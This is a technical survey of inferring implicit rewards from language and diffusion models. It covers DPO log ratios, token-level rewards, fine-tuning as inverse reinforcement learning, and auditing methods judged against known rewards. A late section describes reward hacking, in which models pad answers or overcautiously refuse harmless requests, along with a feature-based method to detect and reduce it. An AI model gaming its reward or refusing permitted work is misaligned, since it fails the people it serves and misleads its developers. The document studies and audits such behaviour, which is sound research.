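Inferring a reward is in some ways easier for a language model than for a person. Anyone who has the model can compute the probability of every token, and the dynamics are known. Developers who fine-tune with reinforcement learning also choose the objective, so they know how an ideally trained model would behave under any given reward. They can invert that calculation to infer a reward from the model.

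### From a reward to a model and back

After fitting a reward $r$ to annotators' comparisons, the usual method trains the model to maximise, for each prompt $x$,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. This is the objective of an entropy-regularised agent, except that the bonus is for staying close to the starting model and not for randomness in general. To find the maximum, define

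$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the first equation for $r$ and putting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\sum_y\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. Under $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

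This optimum was already well known when *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned it round to express the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. A developer can therefore use the log ratios in place of the rewards in the formula for the annotators' choices, and train the model directly on those choices.

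### What the log ratio fixes

Suppose a starting model responds to a prompt with a full answer 60% of the time, a brief answer 30% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. After fine-tuning, these become 30%, 60% and 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are −0.69 for the full answer, 0.69 for the brief one and 0 for the refusal. The refusal scores higher than the full answer, even though the fine-tuned model gives the full answer three times as often, because the implicit reward measures how fine-tuning changed each response's probability.

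The log ratios determine only the differences between these three rewards. Adding 5 to all three leads to the same fine-tuned model, and the developer could add a different amount for every other prompt. The log ratios therefore can't show whether a brief answer to this prompt has a higher reward than a brief answer to another. This doesn't matter as long as the model writes single answers, because it never chooses its prompt.

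The differences are also in units of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same two models imply that a brief answer is worth 0.139 more than a full one, not 1.39 more. A developer knows which $\beta$ they used, but an outsider may not, and fine-tuning on demonstrations does not involve a $\beta$ at all. (Someone without the starting model cannot compute the ratio in the first place.)

Even the sign of an implicit reward is a matter of convention. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, point out that the starting model's own answers always have a negative implicit reward on average (−0.21 in the example), unless fine-tuning changed nothing. They use this to explain why direct preference optimisation often makes the annotators' preferred answers less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred answers first and then use the result as the starting model.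 The preferred answers are then typical of the starting model, so their average log ratio has to fall below zero, and that of the rejected answers falls further.

If training reaches the optimum, the implicit reward equals the reward the developer trained on, up to a constant for each prompt. *PRDP* (2024), which presents a method for fine-tuning image generators, proves that a model is optimal for a reward if and only if, for any two outputs from the same prompt, the difference between their log ratios equals the difference between their rewards divided by $\beta$. If training stops early or the network cannot represent the optimum, the implicit reward differs from the training reward, and the finished model is optimal for the implicit one.

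### Rewards for single tokens

The derivation above treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues redo it one token at a time, without discounting. Here $s'$ is the text $s$ with token $a$ added. The penalty makes the model an entropy-regularised agent with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$ and with $\beta\log\pi_{\text{start}}(a|s)$ added to its reward. The reward formula from Cao and colleagues' first theorem then becomes

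$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a|s)} + v(s) - v(s')$$

As before, $v$ can be any list of numbers, except that it must be zero once the answer has ended. So the reward for a single token is as ambiguous as any other reward inferred from one noisy agent. The total for a whole answer is not, because each $v$ that one token subtracts, the next token adds back:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)} + v(x)$$

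Here $v(x)$ is the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ from before.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the two tokens in the answer "Not sure", raising "Not" from 0.1 to 0.3 and "sure" after it from 0.5 to 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the log ratios are 1.10 and 0.18, which sum to 1.28. If $v$ is 1.10 after "Not" and zero elsewhere, the first token's reward is 0 and the second's is 1.28. If $v$ is 3 after "Not" instead, the rewards are −1.90 and 3.18. All of these rewards make the same model optimal, provided that every other token that could follow "Not" gets the same addition to its reward as "sure".

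Rafailov and colleagues also examined the log ratios of individual tokens. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token-level log ratios identified both errors, even though direct preference optimisation had trained the model only on comparisons of whole summaries. This is useful to a developer looking for mistakes, but the log ratios are only one version of the reward, the one in which $v$ is zero everywhere, which is the counterpart of the myopic reward. The same model is also optimal for a reward that is zero until the last token and then scores the whole summary, which is closer to what the annotators did. Under that reward, the low log ratio at "250" marks the point where a bad final score became likely.

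Some developers use these partial sums to score unfinished solutions to mathematics problems. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes a mismatch in one common method, which trains the log ratios only on whether complete solutions are correct but applies them to incomplete ones. The training labels constrain the complete sum but not the partial sums that lead to it.

As an earlier section explained, a deadline sometimes removes this kind of ambiguity because an agent returns to the same state with different amounts of time left. A language model cannot do this, because every token makes the text longer and so the model never returns to an earlier prefix. With a fixed length limit, it always reaches a given prefix with the same number of tokens remaining. A reward that depends on the prefix can therefore change freely with time, and in that case a deadline does not help. This follows from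 how text works, but it is not a theorem in the papers on deadlines.

A developer might resolve this ambiguity by training a second model on the same reward with a shorter length limit, so that some prefixes are nearer to the end. Assuming that a token's reward depends only on the last few words might also help, because short strings of words recur. Reading more answers from the same model would not resolve the ambiguity.

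### Fine-tuning on demonstrations as inverse reinforcement learning

We can also compute the log ratio for a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, even though its training uses no explicit reward. Two papers from 2025 argue that this kind of imitation is inverse reinforcement learning.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, compare it with *inverse soft Q-learning*, an existing method that searches over action values $Q$ and computes the reward from them as $Q(s,a) - V(s')$. The method looks for the reward under which the demonstrated total falls least short of the best the agent could expect from the start, counting the bonus for randomness. If nothing else restricts the reward and $\beta$ is 1, that objective for one demonstrated answer is

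$$\sum_t\left[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\right] - V(s_0) = \sum_t\left[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\right] = \sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

The first step only regroups the values, which is possible because the value at the end of the answer is zero. The second applies the softmax formula. The result is the log probability of the demonstration, which ordinary fine-tuning maximises.

The equivalence is correct, but it is the same one Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for maximum causal entropy methods. The recovered reward is again just the log of the fitted policy, up to potential shaping.

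Li and colleagues found that they could not use this reward directly, because log probabilities are never positive and maximising their sum favours short answers. They therefore subtracted the log probability under a checkpoint of the same model saved halfway through fine-tuning, so their reward measures what the second half of training added. In one example, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward gave the wrong digit a low score. They then trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters further on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts as before, and the resulting models consistently beat ordinarily fine-tuned ones on tests of following instructions. This is good evidence that the reward is useful for training, but weaker evidence about what the demonstrators wanted, because the same demonstrations would have given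 a different reward if Li and colleagues had subtracted a different checkpoint.

They also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, one that curves upwards everywhere, like a sum of squares. Such a penalty selects a single reward from those that differ only by shaping, so the penalty, not the demonstrations, resolves the ambiguity. The result also doesn't seem to apply to ordinary fine-tuning, because the equivalence above assumes no such penalty.

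Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from a different objective, which is to match how often the demonstrators visit each state and take each action, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. They rewrite this as a search over rewards, where the best model for each reward is the $\pi^*$ derived above, and substitute the log ratio for the reward. If they measure the mismatch by *total variation distance*, the objective reduces to the log probability of the demonstrations plus terms that do not depend on the model being trained.

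One of those terms is the starting model's log probability. It is constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning keeps the model near its starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest compensating with a lower learning rate. In one comparison, the lower rate raised a model's win rate, measured after later preference training, from 15.6% to 21.5%.

The derivation needs two simplifications that matter here. Its formula for total variation holds only for rewards within a fixed range, while log ratios can be arbitrarily large. It also assumes, "without loss of generality", that the value of every state after the first is initially zero. That is a harmless starting point for a calculation, but these are the values that the demonstrations leave undetermined.

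Neither result shows that the implicit reward equals the demonstrators' reward. With enough demonstrations and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning reproduces the demonstrators' probabilities, so the implicit reward becomes the log ratio of their probabilities to the starting model's. This equals the demonstrators' reward only if they chose answers by trading off that reward against staying close to the starting model's probabilities. Annotators who write answers without seeing the model don't choose them this way.

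### Two diffusion models

The same construction works for generators that do not produce tokens. A *diffusion model* makes an image, or a planned route, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step a network estimates the *score*, which is the direction in which the log probability of the sample rises fastest. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, define the *relative reward* $\rho$ of two such models as the function whose gradient, added to the first model's score, gives the second model's:

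$$\nabla\rho(x) = \nabla\log p_2(x) - \nabla\log p_1(x)$$

Integrating both sides gives $\rho = \log(p_2/p_1)$ plus a constant. So if both models' scores are exact, the relative reward exists and is unique up to a constant at each noise level.

Real networks only approximate the scores, and the difference between two approximations may not be the gradient of any function. Nuti and colleagues therefore trained a small network whose gradient comes as close to the difference as possible. They tested this method on simulated mazes, using a base model trained on routes between random points and 32 expert models, each trained on routes to one goal. The learned reward peaked at the expert's true goal in 78% of cases. The choice of base model helped, because random routes favour no particular goal. If the base model had preferred another part of the maze, the relative reward would have included a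 penalty for going there.

They also compared Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a version designed to avoid inappropriate images. The learned reward distinguished the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy and gave low scores to violent or hateful images. But the safer version has exactly the same weights as the original and differs only in its procedure for sampling images, so the reward describes a difference that didn't come from fine-tuning.

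### Every pair of models has an implicit reward

The safer image generator is a typical case. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model counts as a reward-trained version of any other. The main condition is that both models give some probability to the same answers. For example, a model damaged by adding random noise to its weights would be exactly optimal for a reward equal to the log ratio of its probabilities to the original model's. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) gives a practical example for a relative of diffusion models. Its training objective contains no reward term but has an equivalent reward, $\log(q/p_{\text{start}})/(1+\beta)$, where $q$ is the distribution the model is learning to match.

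The existence of an implicit reward is therefore not evidence that a model pursues anything. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a single model is always optimal for some token-level reward, though that reward may be very irregular.

The best reply is that a reward can still be used to make predictions that might fail. Computing the log ratio on a new prompt does not test the reward, because the ratio is calculated from the model's own probabilities on that prompt and will always match them. A test has to use the reward to predict something else, such as which answers people will prefer or how another model will behave when the reward is used to steer it.

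Nuti and colleagues ran a test of the first kind with simulated walking robots. They extracted a reward from a poor model and an expert one, then used it to steer a third model of middling ability that was not involved in the extraction. This raised the third model's average score over three tasks from 71.4 to 78.8. Steering with a network trained to distinguish expert movements from poor ones raised it to 75.7. *Proxy tuning*, a method for language models that Rafailov and colleagues discuss, works in a similar way. It multiplies a large model's token probabilities by the ratio of a small fine-tuned model's probabilities to those of its untuned counterpart.

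Christian and colleagues studied Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which are not related by fine-tuning. They had noticed that reward models built on Llama give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma give higher scores to words about relationships. The difference held even between reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. They then computed the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

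To get this result, they had to alter the log ratio. The largest raw values belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous, so they multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. They chose this weighting after fine-tuning a model to favour ten words about authority and checking which measure recovered the words best. The agreement with the trained reward models is therefore limited to the part of the implicit reward that concerns things the models are likely to say. It is evidence that the log ratio captures a lasting difference between the two families, but it does not show that Llama pursues freedom, because a mere habit of giving that answer would produce the same ratio.

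### Ranking answers that other people wrote

A developer can also judge answers with the implicit reward instead of a separately trained reward model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) does this to train a stronger model without further annotation. The method's success depends on whether the log ratio correctly ranks answers the model did not write.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the implicit reward with an *explicit reward model*, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Both were trained from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same loss function. Earlier studies found that implicit reward models usually rank new answers less accurately than explicit ones. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark covering diverse preferences, later found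 the same for models that share a network.

One possible reason is that checking an answer is often easier than writing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) finds this the best-supported explanation of why training with a separate reward model tends to produce better language models. But Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model, although it is also a generator, does not have to learn to write correct answers in order to check them. It can score correct answers higher than incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$ without raising their total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so if that probability was one in a trillion, it can stay tiny.

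They confirmed this with a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it could not produce a single correct route. This rules out the explanation for ranking accuracy, but leaves open Swamy and colleagues' claim about the quality of the language models that training produces.

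Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each kind of reward changes during training. In an explicit model whose internal representations stay fixed, a training example raises a new answer's score if that answer's representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer usually gains too. In an implicit model, the exact tokens matter because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Making "Yes" more likely therefore takes probability from alternatives such as "Sure", and making "No" less likely gives some to "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit model ranks answers absent from training no better than chance.

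In a controlled test, four small models were trained to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing with it. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new statements. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance, because they almost always preferred disagreement to agreement.

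The low scores are weak evidence about whether the model would agree in its own answers, because it would rarely write any of the paraphrases. Treating that reward as the model's goal would therefore be misleading, since it would imply that the model aims to disagree in unfamiliar words. The original comparisons don't show which ranking of the paraphrases is right either, because both kinds of model fit them perfectly.

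The gap was smaller in more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly. The reworded answers for the chat-trained models were paraphrases or translations into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
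| General chat | Reworded answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models trained on chat judged mathematics and code almost ten points better than their explicit counterparts, and sensitivity to wording does not explain why. Razin and colleagues ruled out two other causes of the gap between implicit and explicit reward models: the representations of unfinished answers, which only the implicit reward uses, and division by the starting model's probability.

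## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to language models

Computing an implicit reward directly requires the token probabilities of both models. Li and colleagues had these, but people outside the company that trained a model can often only send it prompts and read its answers. Since 2024, several groups have tried to infer a model's reward from its answers, using models they trained on a known reward so that they could check the result. These methods query the trained model, and usually the starting model too, so they use far more than the fine-tuning dataset.

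### Recovering a toxicity reward

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In the first demonstration, the smaller model completed sentences such as "The neighbour is" with an adjective. The true reward was about 0.5 for an adjective on a list of harmless words, about −0.5 for one on a list of toxic words, and 0 for any other word. The scores for listed words included random noise of up to 0.2. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of 500 completions were toxic and 217 were harmless. Afterwards, 499 were harmless and none were toxic.

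They then fitted a new reward that had to score the trained model's harmless answers above the original model's toxic ones. It classified about 80% of the examples correctly, and its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40. Even a reward that separated the groups perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.5, because the true scores within each group differed only by noise. However, they excluded the original model's 217 harmless answers from the fit. An auditor who didn't already know that the reward was about toxicity could not have made that selection.

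The larger experiment relied even more on knowing the answer. Its successful rewards came from 1,500 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, which stood in for the outputs of a perfectly trained model. On 500 further comments, the reward built on the 70-million-parameter model was right about 75% of the time and the one built on the 410-million-parameter model about 85%. (Joselowitz and colleagues also give figures of 84% and 88.5%, which do not match their breakdown of the test results.)

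The true reward was a toxicity classifier, and the reward recovered from the larger model agreed with it on 72% of the test comments. A failed reward that classified every comment as harmless agreed with it on 64%. In 14.6% of cases, the recovered reward matched the human label and the true reward did not. That is an advantage in a toxicity filter, but an accurate reconstruction would reproduce the true reward's mistakes. The recovered reward was also more sensitive to wording. A polite paraphrase of one comment changed the true score only from 5.21 to 5.28 but lowered the recovered score from 18.3 to 7.8.

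Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. For the larger model, the rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.3% under the recovered reward and to 22.2% under the true one, changes too small to show whether the two rewards are alike.

### Is it useful that several rewards fit?

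The fitting procedure ran for 60 rounds, each using 100 of the 1,500 comments and producing a reward. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues compare eight of these rewards that classified comments about equally well. Some gave harmless text high positive scores, while others gave toxic text strongly negative scores. The researchers regard this variety as a strength, because each reward is a plausible interpretation of the model and may correspond to a different human preference. A developer could pick a stricter or more lenient reward to suit the task, or combine several.

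Reporting several rewards is more honest than reporting one, and comments on which they disagree are good candidates for human review. But some differences between rewards don't matter. Suppose one reward gives 10 to harmless text and 0 to toxic text, and another gives 0 and −10. They differ only by a constant, which has no effect on a model that writes single answers, even though the first seems to encourage harmless text and the second to punish toxic text. The size of the gap between the scores and the ranking of borderline comments do matter. A wider gap, for example, moves the model further for the same penalty $\beta$.

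The experiment also had only one true reward, so the differences between the eight recovered rewards cannot reflect different human preferences. They come from stopping the same procedure at different times. A developer who chooses the strictest of the eight is applying a selection rule, as Ng and Russell did. This may be a sensible way to choose a reward for training another model, but it provides no evidence about the model under audit.

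### Giving more weight to failures

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity. They gave toxic prompts to a starting model and to a version trained against a toxicity classifier, and collected 20,000 pairs of completions. In each pair, they treated the trained model's completion $o^+$ as preferred to the starting model's completion $o^-$. Their method identifies *failures*, pairs that the current reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally, and trains a second component of the reward on them under a stricter requirement.

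They prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit. In one version, the ordinary requirement is that $R(o^+) - R(o^-)$ be at least some margin $M$, and for failures they raise the margin to $M'$. Some rewards that met the old requirement do not meet the new one. But multiplying any reward that met the old requirement by $M'/M$ makes every gap at least $M'$, so the rescaled reward meets the new one. Any ranking of answers that was possible before is therefore still possible, and the higher margin excludes only some scalings of the reward. The method adds no observations that could exclude more.

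A second difficulty is that a failure need not be a mistake in the reward. Suppose the starting model answers a prompt politely half the time and rudely half the time, while the trained model is polite 80% of the time. In 40% of pairs, the trained model is polite and the starting model is rude. In 10% it is the other way round. If we fit the usual formula for comparisons to these pairs, the reward for politeness exceeds the reward for rudeness by

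$$\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 1.39$$

This equals the difference between the two log ratios, so the fitted reward is correct. It still ranks the 10% of pairs "wrongly", because the trained model is sometimes rude. Doubling the weight on those pairs would halve the gap to 0.69, and multiplying it by five would give rudeness a higher reward than politeness. No reward can rank all of these conflicting pairs correctly, so the set in the theorem would be empty. Patel and colleagues start with a weight of 10 on failures and reduce it during training, which should limit this distortion. They acknowledge that their method may treat an ambiguous preference as an error.

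Their results are consistent with this problem. They measured the distance between each recovered reward and the true one after removing differences in units and constants. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the standard methods had distances of 0.69 and 0.71, and the self-supervised failure-aware versions had distances of 0.85 and 0.82. By this measure the self-supervised versions were the least faithful, although Patel and colleagues describe the self-supervised method as the most faithful. The failure-aware versions that did get closer than the standard methods, at 0.67 and 0.63, found failures using toxicity labels, which add information but come from someone who already knows what the reward is about.

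The failure-aware reward was nevertheless a better toxicity classifier. It classified 82% of 10,000 comments from another source correctly, compared with 77% for a standard method. When Patel and colleagues trained a model on each reward, about 6% of outputs were toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard one and 4% with the true one. So the method can produce a reward that is more useful but further from the true one. For every method, the recovered reward got closer to the true one as the share of pairs contrasting a toxic completion with a harmless one increased.

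### Keeping a probability distribution over rewards

Another response to ambiguity is to report it. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests that auditors treat the search for a model's reward as a problem of partial identification and report a distribution over plausible rewards. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, had built a method of this type. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(o) = \theta^\top\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ comes from a language model's internal representation of the text. Before seeing any data, they give each weight in $\theta$ a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. They then update the distribution using pairs of completions, with

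$$P(o^+ \text{ preferred to } o^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\theta^\top(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. They split the pairs into five batches and updated after each one. The true reward was again a toxicity classifier, and the models had up to about a billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed with every batch and the reward's accuracy improved. They interpret the narrowing as a systematic reduction in non-identifiability.

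Each batch adds observations, which a heavier weight on old pairs does not, but they are of the same kind, so they mainly reduce estimation error. Suppose the trained model's completions are always more polite and shorter than the starting model's, by equal amounts. The pairs then determine the sum of the weights on politeness and brevity, but not how to divide it between them, however many batches are added.

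A correct distribution would stay wide in that direction, but Bou and colleagues use an approximation that treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent a known sum with an unknown difference. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data are plentiful, the approximation might give each a final variance of 0.01 when the correct figure is about 0.5. An auditor who relied on it would be almost certain of two weights that the data do not determine.

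Narrowing is also poor evidence that the reward is right. In this approximation, any pair whose completions differ in some feature narrows the distribution, whichever completion is preferred, so the distribution would narrow even if the preferences were random. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence, because a wrong reward might not produce it.

Bou and colleagues also trained the starting model on the average reward after each batch. The reward from the first batch produced broken fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words because they have almost no content. The later rewards produced fluent text with about as little toxicity as the true reward did. They attribute the early failure to insufficient identification. Estimation error is a more likely explanation, because any reward that exactly fits the trained model's probabilities reproduces that model when used with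 the same starting model and penalty. The first reward produced fragments instead, so it must have fit badly, and it was estimated from only a fifth of the data.

An auditor can still use the distribution to detect unfamiliar text. The uncertainty in a completion's reward correlated at 0.989 with the completion's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula, because the reward is a weighted sum of features and more extreme features automatically make that sum more uncertain. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is restricted to rewards of this form, so the uncertainty doesn't account for the possibility that the true reward isn't a weighted sum of these features. Their 2026 conference version extended the method from toxicity to preferences about helpfulness.

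### Comparing a model before and after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, make a more limited claim about what they can recover. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the starting model, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The chance that an answer $y$ came from the trained model is proportional to $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)$. The network therefore does best when its score for each answer equals the log of this ratio plus a constant for the prompt. This score is the implicit reward, estimated without access to either model's probabilities. With only one answer from the starting model, the calculation reduces to the formula that Bou and colleagues use, with $\alpha = 1$.

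Beigi and colleagues prove that their reward is identifiable up to an additive constant for each prompt. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that a reward is identifiable up to potential shaping, which reduces to this constant when a whole answer counts as one action. The scale of the reward is also unknown, because sampled answers do not determine $\beta$.

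They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B, each trained on one of five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards ranked pairs of answers in the same order 84% to 88% of the time. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but using 100,000 pairs or a larger network did not raise it further.

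A shortage of data therefore doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The gap may exist because reinforcement learning stopped short of the optimum, so that the implicit reward itself differed from the true one.

Beigi and colleagues also trained the starting model on each recovered reward and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting models' answers with those of the original trained model. The new models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons, close to the 50% expected of identical models. This is good evidence that the method captured the change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the learned goal, because any reward that fits well should pass this test, and rewards that lead to similar answers on these prompts could still favour different answers on others.

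The method is mainly meant to find *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward, for example by padding its answers. Beigi and colleagues divide the recovered reward into contributions from separate features using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They then look for features that contribute an unusually large amount to the reward of answers already labelled as reward hacking. For models that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, related to repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. For overcautious models, they found 19, related to stock refusals and hedging.

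A score based on these features ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking, compared with 58% to 79% for alternatives such as measuring length. Retraining the overcautious model with a penalty on these features reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labels, which add information about what people object to but not about which reward the model was trained on. If the training reward favoured padding, a perfect reconstruction would favour it too, and nobody could tell from the model's answers that its developers had not intended this. Beigi and colleagues accept that the need for labelled examples limits the method to types of hacking that somebody has anticipated. Any other type could remain in the part of the reward that the method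 treats as clean.

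## What the fine-tuning dataset determines by itself

A researcher who downloads a fine-tuning dataset often has neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one. They can read the prompts and answers but can't compute a log ratio or send the fine-tuned model new prompts, as the auditors in the last section did. Even with unlimited data of the same kind, how much they could learn about a reward depends on whether the dataset consists of demonstrations, comparisons or scored answers.

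### Demonstrations

Suppose the demonstrations are so plentiful that the researcher knows how often each answer to a prompt appears, and that a model fine-tuned on them reproduces these frequencies, $p(y|x)$. The implicit reward is then $\beta\log(p/\pi_{\text{start}})$, up to a constant, but the starting model is unknown. Take any bounded reward $r$ at all and define

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p(y'|x)\,e^{-r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

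If we put this starting model into the earlier formula for the optimal fine-tuned model, the two exponentials cancel and leave $p$. Every bounded reward therefore fits the data, given a suitable starting model. (The bound keeps the sum finite when there are infinitely many possible answers.)

For example, suppose that answers A, B and C to some prompt appear with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that $\beta = 1$. Three possible starting models give three different rewards:

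| Starting probabilities of A, B, C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.59 | −0.11 | −1.20 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.41 | 1.79 | 0.69 |

If the starting model is uniform, more frequent answers have higher rewards. If the starting model already matched the data, all three answers have the same reward. In the last row, the most common answer has the lowest reward because fine-tuning made it less common. Even a reward that puts C five points above the other two would fit the data if the starting model wrote C about once in 1,300 answers.

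In practice the researcher may know that the starting model was one of a dozen public models. Each gives one implicit reward, so a dozen candidate rewards remain.

The demonstrator's reward has a similar problem, although it doesn't depend on a starting model. People who write answers have habits that make some answers more likely than others. To infer what the writers were maximising, the researcher would have to know how often they would write each answer if all answers were equally good. These baseline frequencies take the place of the starting model in the table. If the writers would produce A 90% of the time out of habit, then producing it only 60% of the time suggests that they were avoiding it. This is the unknown planner problem again, with a planner that consists only of habits.

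In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless learn a reward from demonstrations without comparisons. They search for the reward whose optimal model makes the demonstrations most probable. Which model is optimal for a reward depends on a fixed reference model, usually one already fine-tuned on demonstrations. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward, the method would return the log ratio of the demonstrators' probabilities to the reference model's. If the reference model already matched the demonstrators exactly, this ratio would be constant, as in the middle row of the table. Real reference models fit imperfectly, so the learned reward can reflect the remaining differences between them and the demonstrators.

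Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters in this way, and the results compared favourably with ordinary fine-tuning. The reward is evidently useful for training, but it describes a gap between the demonstrations and one particular model. Zeng and colleagues also prove that a finite dataset approximates an unlimited supply of demonstrations, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the dataset's size. That result concerns estimation and takes the reference model as given.

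### Comparisons

Comparisons do not need a starting model. Under the usual formula for annotators' choices, which statisticians call the *Bradley–Terry model*, annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with a probability $P$ that depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Solving for that difference gives

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The researcher can estimate $P$ by counting choices. These choices reveal the size of the difference only because annotators, like noisy agents, are inconsistent. Annotators with the rewards in the first row of the table would prefer B to A 33% of the time, compared with 50% for the second row and 90% for the third. So if annotators share the reward in question, asking enough of them to compare A with B would distinguish three explanations that no number of demonstrations could tell apart.

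In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call one source of data no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. When the starting model and $\beta$ are known, comparisons are exactly as ambiguous as answers sampled from the optimal model, because both determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. When the starting model is unknown, comparisons still determine those differences, but sampled answers determine none of them.

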